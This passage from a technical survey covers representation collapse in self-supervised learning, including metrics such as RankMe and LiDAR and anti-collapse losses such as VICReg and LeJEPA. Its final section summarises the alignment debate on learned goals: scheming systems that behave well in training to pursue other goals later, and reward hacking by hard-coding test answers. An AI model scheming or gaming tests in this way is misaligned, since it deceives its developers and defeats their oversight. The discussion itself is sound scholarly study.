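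α-ReQ and RankMe both require computing the spectrum, which takes work proportional to $nd^2$ for $n$ images represented by $d$ numbers each. With $n = 25{,}600$ and $d = 2{,}048$, that is about 110 billion multiplications, a small job for a graphics processor.

α-ReQ's weakness is that it assumes a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that this assumption fails on projector outputs, and earlier work had shown that it also fails under collapse, which is what α-ReQ is meant to detect here. When Garrido and colleagues used α-ReQ to choose VICReg's learning rate, it selected a network with 36.2% accuracy, while RankMe selected the best one, with 59.7%. Across all nine settings, α-ReQ's choices were on average 5.7 points below the best.

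### LiDAR and the difference between views

A direction can carry plenty of variance and still be useless for matching views. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore compare two kinds of variation. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the images' average embeddings, each averaged over many views, and let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance of the views around their own image's average, plus a small multiple of the identity so that it can be inverted. *LiDAR* applies the effective-rank formula to the eigenvalues of

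$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Along a single direction, LiDAR uses the variance between images divided by the variance between views. Suppose two directions both have a total variance of 1. In the first, 0.9 comes from differences between images and 0.1 from differences between views. In the second, the shares are reversed. The embeddings have an effective rank of 2, but the two ratios are 9 and 0.11, so LiDAR, which is the effective rank of these ratios, is only 1.07.

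Thilak and colleagues trained many networks on ImageNet with different settings and asked how well each measure ordered them by linear evaluation. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance. A tau of 0.2 means that about 60% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.8 means about 90%. They also tried RankMe on altered images, the kind the network sees in training, instead of clean ones:

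| Method and networks compared | RankMe | RankMe, altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, planned grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec, planned grid | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SimCLR, after 100 epochs | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

RankMe did much worse here than in its own study. LiDAR did better in most rows, but a metric that ordered the networks well did not always select a good one. Among the 20 I-JEPA networks with random settings, the best reached 69.0% accuracy. Selecting by RankMe gave one with 53.4%, despite its tau of 0.83. Selecting by LiDAR gave one with 61.2%, or 66.9% when LiDAR was computed from the EMA target. Neither study included BYOL or SimSiam. The most similar methods tested were I-JEPA and data2vec, both masked-prediction methods with an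 EMA target.

I-JEPA was also the clearest case of higher rank without better features. Its effective rank rose sharply early in training and then fell quickly, and its accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. LiDAR started low, and its rise followed accuracy more closely.

LiDAR needs many views of each image. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for I-JEPA, and 10,000 images with 10 views each for VICReg. Embedding all those views took more time than inverting the matrix. With VICReg's longer embeddings, LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy. It also gives its highest scores to anything that stays the same between views and differs between images, including a fixed, irrelevant background.

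### An audit of a robot controller

*JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot controller to predict an expert's next actions and the embedding of the camera image 0.2 seconds later. The same encoder produces the future embedding, with a stop-gradient and no EMA target. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the embedding loss, but the action loss should prevent this because the controller must tell images apart to choose the right movement.

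In September 2026 they published an audit of whether it does. It covered 42 runs, made up of seven tasks and three random seeds, each with the full method and with a control that predicted only actions. From each run they took the best and the latest checkpoint, 84 in all, and embedded a fixed set of 4,096 samples. Besides effective rank, they measured the share of variance outside the 32 strongest directions:

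$$\mathrm{TE32} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \leq 32}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

They set the boundary for low rank at 0.05 before looking at the results. They also tested whether each prediction was closer to its own target than to any of 255 others, which would happen 0.4% of the time by chance.

No network collapsed completely, but some checkpoints reached or crossed the boundary. On two tasks, the encoder did. The action-only controls also had low values on those tasks, so predicting embeddings was probably not the cause. The robot still succeeded in 92.5% and 96.7% of trials on the two tasks, so the low rank did not prevent good control. A task may not need many directions, which makes any fixed threshold risky.

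The most informative result came from a separate run on one task with one seed, in which Xu and colleagues removed the action loss:

| | With action loss | Without action loss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, out of 384 | 181 | 24 |
| TE32 | 0.170 | 0.0014 |
| Cosine similarity of two samples | 0.021 | 0.918 |
| Predictions matched to the right target | 0.525 | 0.976 |

The embeddings shrank to about 24 dimensions and became nearly parallel, yet the network did better on the test that matches predictions to targets. That test only compares distances with one another, so shrinking them all equally doesn't affect it, and a target that varies in few directions is easier to predict. The network would also have passed a test that only checks whether outputs differ. The standard-deviation check would have partly revealed the problem, because an average cosine of 0.918 implies a spread of about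 29% of the healthy value.

The loss would also have been misleading early on. In four other runs, the embedding loss fell by 97.7% over the first 1,000 steps, while every run crossed the low-rank boundary. TE32 later partly recovered.

### Stopping rules that never fired

Guetschel and colleagues monitored their JEPAs for brain recordings automatically. Their program would halt a run under any of three conditions:

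- The standard deviation of the encoder's outputs stays below 0.01 for 200 steps in a row.
- The prediction loss exceeds 10,000, a sign that training has diverged after a collapse.
- The prediction loss falls below 0.001 within the first 500 steps, a sign that the network has found a constant.

No run triggered any of these rules. Yet when the masks hid all electrodes at once, scores on later tasks started to fall after about three epochs and kept falling. This is the failure that Guetschel and colleagues call bias-inflation collapse. To see what had happened, they split the embedding of recording $n$ at electrode $c$ and time $t$ into two parts:

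$$z(n,c,t) = \mu(c,t) + \delta(n,c,t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over recordings, and $\delta$ is what distinguishes one recording from another. During training, $\mu$ grew to two or three times its original size, and $\delta$ shrank to between a fifth and a tenth of its original size. For each position, the encoder then returned nearly the same vector regardless of brain activity.

The fixed vectors differed between positions, so the outputs in a batch still had a large standard deviation. The loss approached zero over several epochs, which was too slow to trigger the third rule. Effective rank would not have detected the collapse either. If one electrode always has the embedding (1, 0) and another always has (0, 1), the effective rank is 2, the highest possible, even though the embeddings contain no information about the recording. In the failed network, the effective rank of the table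 rose from about 5 to about 25.

A measure that holds the position fixed does detect the failure. Guetschel and colleagues divided the spread across recordings by the spread across electrodes. On two test datasets, this ratio was between 0.36 and 0.56 for networks trained with smaller masks, and between 0.024 and 0.047 for the network that failed. Over ten networks, the logarithm of the ratio correlated with the final score at 0.95 on one dataset and 0.91 on the other. The calculation requires the same electrodes in every recording, but the training data mixed many electrode layouts. They also tried a version that works within single recordings, but they advise against using it to stop training because they had set its thresholds on the same three runs it was supposed to separate.

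### Where, when and on how many samples

The choice of layer matters because the projector's output can appear uncollapsed even when the encoder has collapsed, and later tasks use only the encoder. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the projector's output and found that it predicted the encoder's accuracy. For VICReg, however, LiDAR worked well only on the encoder's output. I-JEPA has no projector, and there LiDAR ranked the networks in the planned grid better when computed from the trained encoder (0.82) than from the EMA target (0.68). Measuring both the encoder and the projector is safer. If an encoder produces one embedding per patch or electrode, it also makes sense to measure variation at each position separately.

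An effective rank can't exceed the number of samples, so one of SimSiam's default batches of 512 images is too few to measure all of the network's 2,048 directions. Garrido and colleagues found 25,600 images sufficient for an accurate estimate. These can come from the training data, because a network's rank on ImageNet had a correlation above 0.99 with its rank on other datasets. Using the same samples every time ensures that any change in rank comes from the network.

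A single measurement of rank is hard to interpret because rank can dip early and recover, as in the robot controller, or rise early and fall, as in I-JEPA. It is reasonable to check the standard deviation at every step and the spectrum at every saved checkpoint, then compare the curves with those from a successful run of the same method. The method should be the same because Garrido and colleagues warn against comparing ranks between methods, and LiDAR depends on how each method creates its views.

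Features can be useless even when all of these metrics look healthy. Thilak and colleagues note that a random network can have a high effective rank, and that multiplying the inputs by a suitable matrix can produce almost any spectrum. Randomly reassigning a good encoder's embeddings among images, so that the dog gets the boat's vector, leaves the set of vectors unchanged. The standard deviation, RankMe and α-ReQ therefore stay the same, as does LiDAR if all views of an image are reassigned together. But a classifier trained on these embeddings would do no better than chance on new images, and detecting this takes at least a few labels.

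## Is it safer to rule out collapse in the loss itself?

Measurements can reveal collapse in an encoder, but they don't remove its cause, because a constant output still minimizes the losses of BYOL and SimSiam. Other methods change the loss so that a constant output gives a high loss. Most of these methods don't need a stop-gradient or an EMA target. Their protection against collapse depends on how heavily the loss weights variation and where in the network that variation is measured.

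### What a constant costs in VICReg and Barlow Twins

*VICReg* (2021) combines a matching term with two penalties. For a batch of $N$ images with embeddings $z_n$ and $z'_n$ of length $d$, the terms are

$$s = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_n \|z_n - z'_n\|^2, \qquad v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The invariance term $s$ pulls the two views together. The variance term $v$ penalizes each number $z^j$ whose standard deviation across the batch is below $\gamma$, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) describes as typically fixed at 1. The covariance term $c$ penalizes correlated numbers, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The whole loss is

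$$L = \lambda_s s + \lambda_v\left[v(Z) + v(Z')\right] + \lambda_c\left[c(Z) + c(Z')\right]$$

At a constant embedding, $s$ and $c$ are both zero, but $v = \gamma - \sqrt{\epsilon}$. With VICReg's values of $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $v$ is 0.99 for each view, so the loss is $1.98\lambda_v$. The covariance term penalizes dimensional collapse. If half the embeddings are at (1, 1, 1) and half at (−1, −1, −1), every coordinate has variance 1 and $v$ is zero, but the six off-diagonal covariances are all 1, so $c = 6/3 = 2$.

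When the output is exactly constant, the gradient is still zero, as in BYOL. But the variance penalty is highest there, so with a large enough $\lambda_v$, training amplifies any small difference between images. *Drive vs. Decay* finds a similar effect in its linear model, where adding a VICReg or SIGReg term lowers the ratio of drive to decay above which a direction grows.

*Barlow Twins* (2021) uses correlations between the two views instead. Let $R_{ij}$ be the correlation, across the batch, between number $i$ of one view's embedding and number $j$ of the other's. The loss, which *BarlowRL* (2023) also applies to reinforcement learning, is

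$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda_o\sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2$$

The loss is zero when each number agrees perfectly across views and is uncorrelated with every other number. Computing a correlation involves subtracting the averages and dividing by the standard deviations, which gives 0/0 for a constant embedding. If the code adds a small number to the denominator, every correlation becomes 0 and the loss is $d$, or 2,048 for embeddings of SimSiam's length. Without the subtraction, every correlation would be 1 or −1 for a constant with no zero entries. The first sum would then be zero, and only the second would penalize the constant.

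Uelwer and colleagues note that the diagonal terms of Barlow Twins and VICReg look alike but serve different purposes. Barlow Twins makes each number in the embedding agree across views, while VICReg makes it vary within one view. As a result, Barlow Twins' loss is the same whether embeddings vary by 1 or by a thousandth, whereas VICReg's variance term penalizes any spread below a minimum.

### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

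*LeJEPA*, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published in November 2025, pushes the whole distribution of the embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

The argument for this target assumes that later tasks are unknown; if the task were known, a different distribution could be better. In linear regression, the variance of an estimated coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of the embeddings along its direction. If two directions each have variance 1, the total coefficient variance is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same sum but give $1/1.9 + 1/0.1 = 10.5$. For a fixed sum, equal variances are therefore best for a linear model. For nonlinear prediction with nearest neighbors or kernel regression, *LeJEPA* proves that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes a measure of average squared bias (for kernel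 regression, an upper bound on that measure) among distributions with the same overall variance.

Comparing clouds of points directly in thousands of dimensions is hard, so the anti-collapse term, SIGReg, tests one direction at a time. At each training step, it draws random unit vectors $a$ and projects every embedding onto each of them, which gives one number $u_n = a \cdot z_n$ per image. It then compares those numbers with a standard Gaussian through their characteristic function, the average of the wave $e^{itu}$ at each frequency $t$:

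$$T(a) = N\int \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{itu_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

SIGReg is the average of $T(a)$ over the directions. If the projections match in every direction, the full distributions match too, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

For a constant embedding at zero, every wave equals 1 and the integral gives $T = 0.41N$, which is 52 for a batch of 128 images. Any other constant embedding gives a value at least as high. A batch drawn from a perfect Gaussian has an expected $T$ of about 1.06, which comes from sampling noise.

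SIGReg can also detect some failures that satisfy VICReg's penalties. One example is an equal mix of points $(x, x)$ and $(x, -x)$, with $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, yet all the points lie on two crossing lines. When the points are projected onto the diagonal, half of them land exactly on zero, which would not happen if they followed a Gaussian. *LeJEPA* placed this distribution in two of 512 dimensions, and gradient descent on SIGReg removed it with only 16 new random directions per step.

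The full LeJEPA loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared distance between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05. LeJEPA uses no predictor, stop-gradient or EMA target. A ViT-Huge model reached 79% accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet. About 50 architectures from eight families also trained successfully on a ten-category subset, with accuracies between 91.5% and 95%.

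### What the proofs cover

The theorems in *LeJEPA* concern the target, the test and its gradients. *LeJEPA* proves that the gradient of $T$ stays bounded for any embeddings, and that matching a fixed number of moments, such as means and variances, does not guarantee a match in distribution. Another theorem bounds the mismatch in untested directions once SIGReg reaches zero on $m$ tested directions. The bound shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2\alpha/(d-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how smooth the density of the embeddings is. When the embedding dimension $d$ is large, the bound helps only if $\alpha$ is very large, and it does not apply to embeddings confined to a few directions, because they have no density. In practice, drawing new directions at every step probably gives stronger protection.

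Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that the LeJEPA encoders with the lowest matching loss recover the hidden variables that generate the data, up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that these variables are a fixed number of independent standard Gaussians, each with correlation $r$ between the two views. They consider only encoders that have one output per hidden variable and satisfy the Gaussian constraint exactly.

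This holds because nonlinear distortions are less correlated across views. The linear part of an output has correlation $r$, the quadratic part $r^2$ and the cubic part $r^3$. With $r = 0.9$, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear part increases the distance between views. Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that in a wider class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian hidden variables give this guarantee. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard background results as given. The first result needs only outputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it does not depend on SIGReg's finer control over the shape of their distribution.

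### When the penalty is too weak

A term that penalizes constant encoders doesn't necessarily exclude them from the global minima. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, October 2026) shows this for a robot controller that adds VICReg's two penalties to a JEPA. Proposition 5.2 assumes that the EMA target equals the encoder. With the best predictor, every constant encoder then has a loss of $\lambda_v(\gamma - \sqrt{\epsilon})$. A positive $\lambda_v$ therefore excludes constant encoders from the global minima only if the architecture can represent another network with a lower loss.

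A calculation for ordinary VICReg shows how small the weight has to be. Suppose each number has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ between views, and different numbers are uncorrelated. As long as the variance penalty is active, the average cost per number is

$$2\lambda_s(1-r)\sigma^2 + 2\lambda_v\left(1 - \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

The best $\sigma$ is zero if $\lambda_v \leq 2\lambda_s(1-r)\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For $r = 0.2$ and VICReg's $\epsilon$, the threshold is $0.016\lambda_s$. If $\lambda_s = 1$ and $\lambda_v = 0.01$, a constant output has the lowest loss of these solutions. If both weights are 1, the best standard deviation is about 0.62, with a loss of 1.375 against 1.98 for a constant output. The loss can therefore favor collapse, but ordinary weights are far from the threshold if the encoder can find features that agree even slightly between views.

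LeJEPA's default also gives collapse a much higher loss than random embeddings. Its published code averages the squared distance over the numbers in an embedding. With a batch of 128 and eight views, two of which serve as targets, a constant embedding has a loss of $0.05 \times 52 = 2.6$. An encoder that gave every view unrelated Gaussian values would have a loss of only about 1.2.

The second part of Lee's proposition rules out dimensional collapse when both penalties are zero on a batch, because the batch's embeddings then span every direction. But $B$ embeddings vary in at most $B - 1$ directions, so both penalties can be zero only if the batch size exceeds the embedding length. Lee trained with batches of 64 and embeddings of length 256, so the two penalties could never both reach zero. They still push the embeddings to spread out, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that the embeddings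 span every direction.

### A healthy projector on a collapsed encoder

Most of these methods apply their penalties to the projector's output, while later tasks use the encoder's. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, September 2026) gives a small example in which the two differ. Let the encoder output $(X, 0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the projector turn this into $(X, |X|)$. The encoder's output varies along only one direction, but the projector's two outputs have variances of 2/3 and 2/9 and a covariance of zero, so they span both directions. Rescaling each to variance 1 would satisfy VICReg's penalties completely.

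SIGReg would reject these three points because they aren't Gaussian. But Demirel and colleagues found that LeJEPA's encoder outputs also had a much lower effective rank than its projector outputs, and that the encoders gave different images very similar embeddings.

Their remedy, SACReg, penalizes the encoder directly. It is based on an analysis of a two-layer linear network with encoder $W_1$ and second layer $W_2$. Under plain gradient descent, $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ stays constant, much like the conserved quantity in Tian and colleagues' equations. If this difference equals $-bI$ for a positive $b$, no singular value of $W_1$ can fall below $\sqrt{b}$. Weight decay alone would shrink the difference to zero, but adding a term in $-\ln\det(W_1W_1^\top)$ to the loss holds it at a negative value.

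For real networks, Demirel and colleagues apply the same idea to the covariance of the embeddings, averaged over the views of each image so that mainly differences between images count. Along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, and with mean zero, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

This is zero at $\sigma^2 = 1$, 1.8 at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and 6.4 at $\sigma^2 = 10^{-6}$. Unlike VICReg's variance term, it has no upper limit as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, unless the code adds a small constant for numerical stability.

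*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) identified a more specific way for a projector to hide a problem. A projector with batch normalization subtracts the batch average, so adding the same vector to every encoder output leaves the projector's output unchanged. Any loss computed on that output therefore gives no gradient for the shared vector. In the paper's networks, differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the encoder output's total squared size at the start of training, and the rest came from a vector that all inputs shared.

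They trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA for controlling simulated robots, with ten random seeds per setting. A run counted as collapsed if differences between inputs made up less than 5% of the encoder's output at the end, and as degraded if they made up between 5% and 50%. The measurements in the last three columns come from the first of two epochs:

| Training | Collapsed, degraded, normal runs | Share from differences (%) | Encoder's effective rank | Control success (%) |
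|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anti-collapse term | 10, 0, 0 | 0.0 | Not meaningful | 24.1 |
| SIGReg on the projector | 5, 5, 0 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 31.9 |
| SIGReg and SADL | 0, 0, 10 | 98.6 | 52.7 | 65.0 |

SADL penalizes the encoder only when its output varies less than the projector's. With this penalty, the collapse rate fell from 50% to 0%, and control success doubled. "Collapse" has a milder meaning here than elsewhere, since a large shared vector doesn't by itself prevent a classifier from telling inputs apart. But the runs with SIGReg alone did have a real problem, as their low effective rank and poor control show. The 50% figure also depends on how the computer calculates attention, which a transformer uses to mix information between patches. With a different implementation of the same operation, none of the ten runs collapsed, although all ten were degraded.

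Where the penalty acts seems to matter more than its exact form. In a related controller called INTACT, a plain variance and covariance penalty on the encoder kept all 15 runs normal over a hundredfold range of weights. Its best average success rate was 94.75%, compared with 95.42% for SADL. With SADL, replacing SIGReg's Gaussian target with a sphere also made little difference, lowering the result from 95.58% to 95.44%. Sun and colleagues tested small transformers. On CIFAR-10, where the ordinary method already worked well, SADL's gain was no larger than the variation between seeds.

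### Freezing the target

A third approach keeps the prediction loss but freezes the target. SALT, the video method in *Rethinking JEPA* (September 2025), uses its pixel-trained network as the frozen target.

If the trained encoder returns a constant, the predictor still receives the hidden position it has to fill in, but it must make the same prediction there for every video. Under SALT's absolute-error loss, the best such prediction is the median of the target at that position. If the target is 1 for half the videos and −1 for the other half, this prediction has an average error of 1, while an encoder that distinguishes the two halves allows an error of 0. The loss discourages collapse only to the extent that the target varies between videos, because it doesn't reward the encoder for information the target lacks.

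*Rethinking JEPA* compared SALT with V-JEPA 2 at two encoder sizes on the same 3.6 million videos. Compute is in the paper's units and includes training the target:

| Encoder and target | Motion recognition (%) | Action recognition (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights, EMA | 68.2 | 83.8 | 1.4 |
| 300 million weights, frozen | 74.9 | 85.4 | 1.2 |
| 600 million weights, EMA | 73.4 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
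| 600 million weights, frozen | 75.4 | 86.0 | 1.5 |

The frozen target gave higher accuracy in both cases, and the larger encoder needed 42% less compute because it learned from the smaller target network. V-JEPA 2's smaller encoder improved to 73.7% on motion when trained on 22 million videos, so part of its deficit came from the smaller dataset.

Freezing the target also makes the loss easier to interpret. Among encoders trained against the same target, a linear fit on training loss explained 95% of the variation in accuracy. However, this approach requires a separate first stage of training. Neither the target network's own loss nor its effective rank predicted how good the trained encoder would be, so choosing a target still takes some trial and error.

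### How the approaches compare

Methods with an EMA target remain hard to outperform on images. Demirel and colleagues compared four methods after 100 epochs of training on ImageNet. DINO and iBOT use an EMA target, while λ-JEPA applies SACReg to both the encoder and the projector. "Transfer" is the average accuracy of linear classifiers on eight other datasets.

| Method | Small transformer: ImageNet, transfer (%) | Medium transformer: ImageNet, transfer (%) |
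|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 62.5, 68.7 | 69.7, 74.2 |
| λ-JEPA | 69.7, 77.6 | 74.2, 80.9 |
| DINO | 70.0, 75.7 | 73.9, 78.3 |
| iBOT | 70.9, 75.9 | 77.0, 80.7 |

Adding protection for the encoder closed most of LeJEPA's gap to the EMA methods. iBOT still led λ-JEPA on ImageNet with both networks, by 1.2 and 2.8 points, while λ-JEPA was slightly ahead on transfer. After 400 epochs with the medium network, iBOT led on both ImageNet (78.5% to 76.0%) and transfer (83.2% to 82.0%), but Demirel and colleagues had not retuned λ-JEPA for the longer run.

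The results are different for video. In each method's longest run, λ-JEPA reached 48.3% on motion recognition, compared with 42.5% for V-JEPA 2 and 40.4% for LeVJEPA, the video version of LeJEPA. On ImageNet, LeVJEPA led with 61.0%, followed by λ-JEPA with 57.1% and V-JEPA 2 with 51.6%. The training lengths and some of the classifiers differed, so small gaps mean little.

The short I-JEPA runs from *Drive vs. Decay* described earlier kept the EMA target. In those runs, SIGReg added 4 points of accuracy, the predictor that starts near the identity added 6.5, and the two together did slightly better than the predictor alone. SIGReg and the predictor raised effective rank about equally, so penalizing low variation is not always the most effective way to get more useful variation.

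The methods also differ in how much tuning and computation they need. LeJEPA has one main weight to tune, worked with batches as small as 128, and has no second network to store or run. Its SIGReg test adds a modest amount of computation. With embeddings of length 2,048 and the recommended 1,024 directions, the projections take half as many multiplications as VICReg's covariance matrix. LeJEPA's training loss also helps in choosing between runs, because its rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.85.

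These are good reasons to put the constraint in the loss, and to apply it to the encoder as well as the projector, if the priority is to train on a new kind of data or with few labels to check the result. The established EMA methods still have an advantage in accuracy on natural images. They have also been used to train larger models, such as DINOv3 with seven billion weights, while LeJEPA's largest reported run had 1.8 billion. λ-JEPA's encoder penalty became unstable when Demirel and colleagues included small local crops, which make an image's average embedding noisier.

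Besides preventing collapse, an EMA target can improve the network, because averaging weights over time often works better than using the latest weights alone, in supervised learning too. LeJEPA's vision transformers gained slightly from an averaged target, which is consistent with this. The two approaches can also be combined. When Demirel and colleagues added SACReg to the encoders of six existing methods, including BYOL and DINO, effective rank and nearest-neighbor accuracy rose in all six.

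## What can a loss's optimum tell us about the trained network?

BYOL and SimSiam normally avoid collapse although a constant output minimizes their losses. This contradicts a common inference: "bad behavior minimizes this loss, so training will produce it." The mirror image of that inference is "good behavior minimizes this loss, so training is safe." Both depend on the same premises:

- The updates follow the gradient of the loss. The updates of BYOL and SimSiam don't follow the gradient of any loss.
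- Training can reach the optimum from its starting point. In the linear model, a direction that starts outside the basin of collapse keeps its signal.
- Training runs long enough to get there.
- The optimum is unique, or all optima behave alike. SimSiam's loss is −1 for a constant encoder, but also for one that matches views perfectly and tells all photographs apart.

A loss's optimum can still help predict the result of training. Without the stop-gradient, SimSiam's updates follow its loss, and the network collapses, as expected from the collapsed optimum. Inferring that a network will be good because its loss has a good optimum also requires assuming that the loss measures everything that matters, including behavior on inputs not seen in training.

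### Many solutions, one outcome

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues assigned random labels to the CIFAR-10 training images. Standard networks learned to reproduce those labels perfectly, although the labels were unrelated to the images. Networks of this size can therefore fit a training set without learning anything that applies to new images.

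*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a related experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues found good and bad solutions for the same training set. They produced the bad ones by adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. These solutions classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions had weights similar to those it found.

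The tendency of a training procedure to prefer some solutions over others is its *implicit bias*. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) worked it out exactly for a linear classifier in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The classifier has weights $w$ and predicts a label $y$ of 1 or −1 from the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its loss is

$$L(w) = \sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right)$$

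If some $w$ classifies every example correctly, making it longer brings the loss as close to zero as desired. Every correct direction is therefore equally good in the limit. Gradient descent still converges to the direction with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

For example, a classifier might be trained on a positive example at (4, 1) and a negative one at (−1, −1). The direction (1, 0) classifies both correctly with a margin of 1, while (1, 1) has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. If the weights start at zero, the first step points along (2.5, 1), and the weights then turn slowly toward (1, 1). The remaining gap shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the direction still depends on how long training runs, even after the classifier gets both examples right. The starting weights don't affect the direction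 that training converges to, unlike in the linear model of BYOL.

Training can also consistently fall short of a known optimum. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained "teacher", so an exact copy minimizes the loss. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students deviate systematically from their teachers, even when both have the same architecture. In most of the settings they tested, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels, for example by being even less sure where the teacher was unsure.

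They trace this to the speed at which gradient descent learns different directions of the data. In linear regression from zero weights, training for a time $t$ learns a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the solution along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A student that trains for time $t$ on a teacher trained for time $T$ learns

$$(1 - e^{-\lambda t})(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

Suppose both train for a time of 5. The teacher learns 99.3% of a strong direction with $\lambda = 1$, and the student learns 98.7%. For a weak direction with $\lambda = 0.01$, the teacher learns 4.9% and the student only 0.24%. If the teacher had stopped training when it had learned 98.7% of the strong direction, it would still have learned 4.2% of the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the effect only for linear regression, but they also observed it in small neural networks. They argue that it is a helpful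 form of regularization, which would explain why students sometimes outperform their teachers despite failing to copy them.

### The dispute about learned goals

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about both inferences. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) challenges the inference that a loss with a good optimum will produce a good network. It argues that a trained network might itself search for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Training selects networks by their behavior, so an internal objective that differs from the loss could still produce good results during training. In the most worrying case, the network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that it can pursue a different goal later.

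In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the first inference. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to a numerical reward. Turner argues that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a highly capable system need not end up seeking reward for its own sake, although many researchers expected that it would. If a robot receives reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its ability to recognize and carry trash, but the robot need not form any thoughts about reward.

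Selection for high reward also doesn't determine what a trained agent will pursue. If a robot receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that pursue it as such.

Some algorithms provably converge to the behavior with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to a system acting in the real world, because it can't explore every option. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. In terms of the premises above, there is an optimum that training can't reach.

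Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods, and had not analyzed how pretraining a language model changes the argument. The claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, because training can produce a system that exploits a flawed reward without seeking reward. For example, a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests earns reward without doing the task, whether or not it values reward.

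Belrose and Pope criticize a *counting argument* from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to the argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because many different goals could motivate this pretense but only a few are the intended ones.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that fit the training problems is

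$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

Nearly all the functions that fit a training set of addition problems give wrong answers to other addition problems, yet trained networks do learn to add. "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" argues that it is a mistake to treat all the possible functions as equally likely, and puts the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters on the essay propose counting settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. But the simplest goal may not be the intended one, so the worry that a network might learn an unintended goal remains. They also point out that a capable schemer would give correct answers during training whatever its goal, so good training performance can't rule out scheming.

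One commenter cites a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The coin was always at the right edge of the training levels, so the data fitted both seeking the coin and going right, and the agent learned the wrong goal of going right. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem, although countless other wrong rules still fitted the data.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the general form of the argument with the condition "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The dispute is therefore about what is known about the training procedure's biases. The addition example is a strong objection to giving every function equal weight. It doesn't show which goals training favors, so it can't by itself support a figure as low as 0.1%.

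### What BYOL and SimSiam contribute

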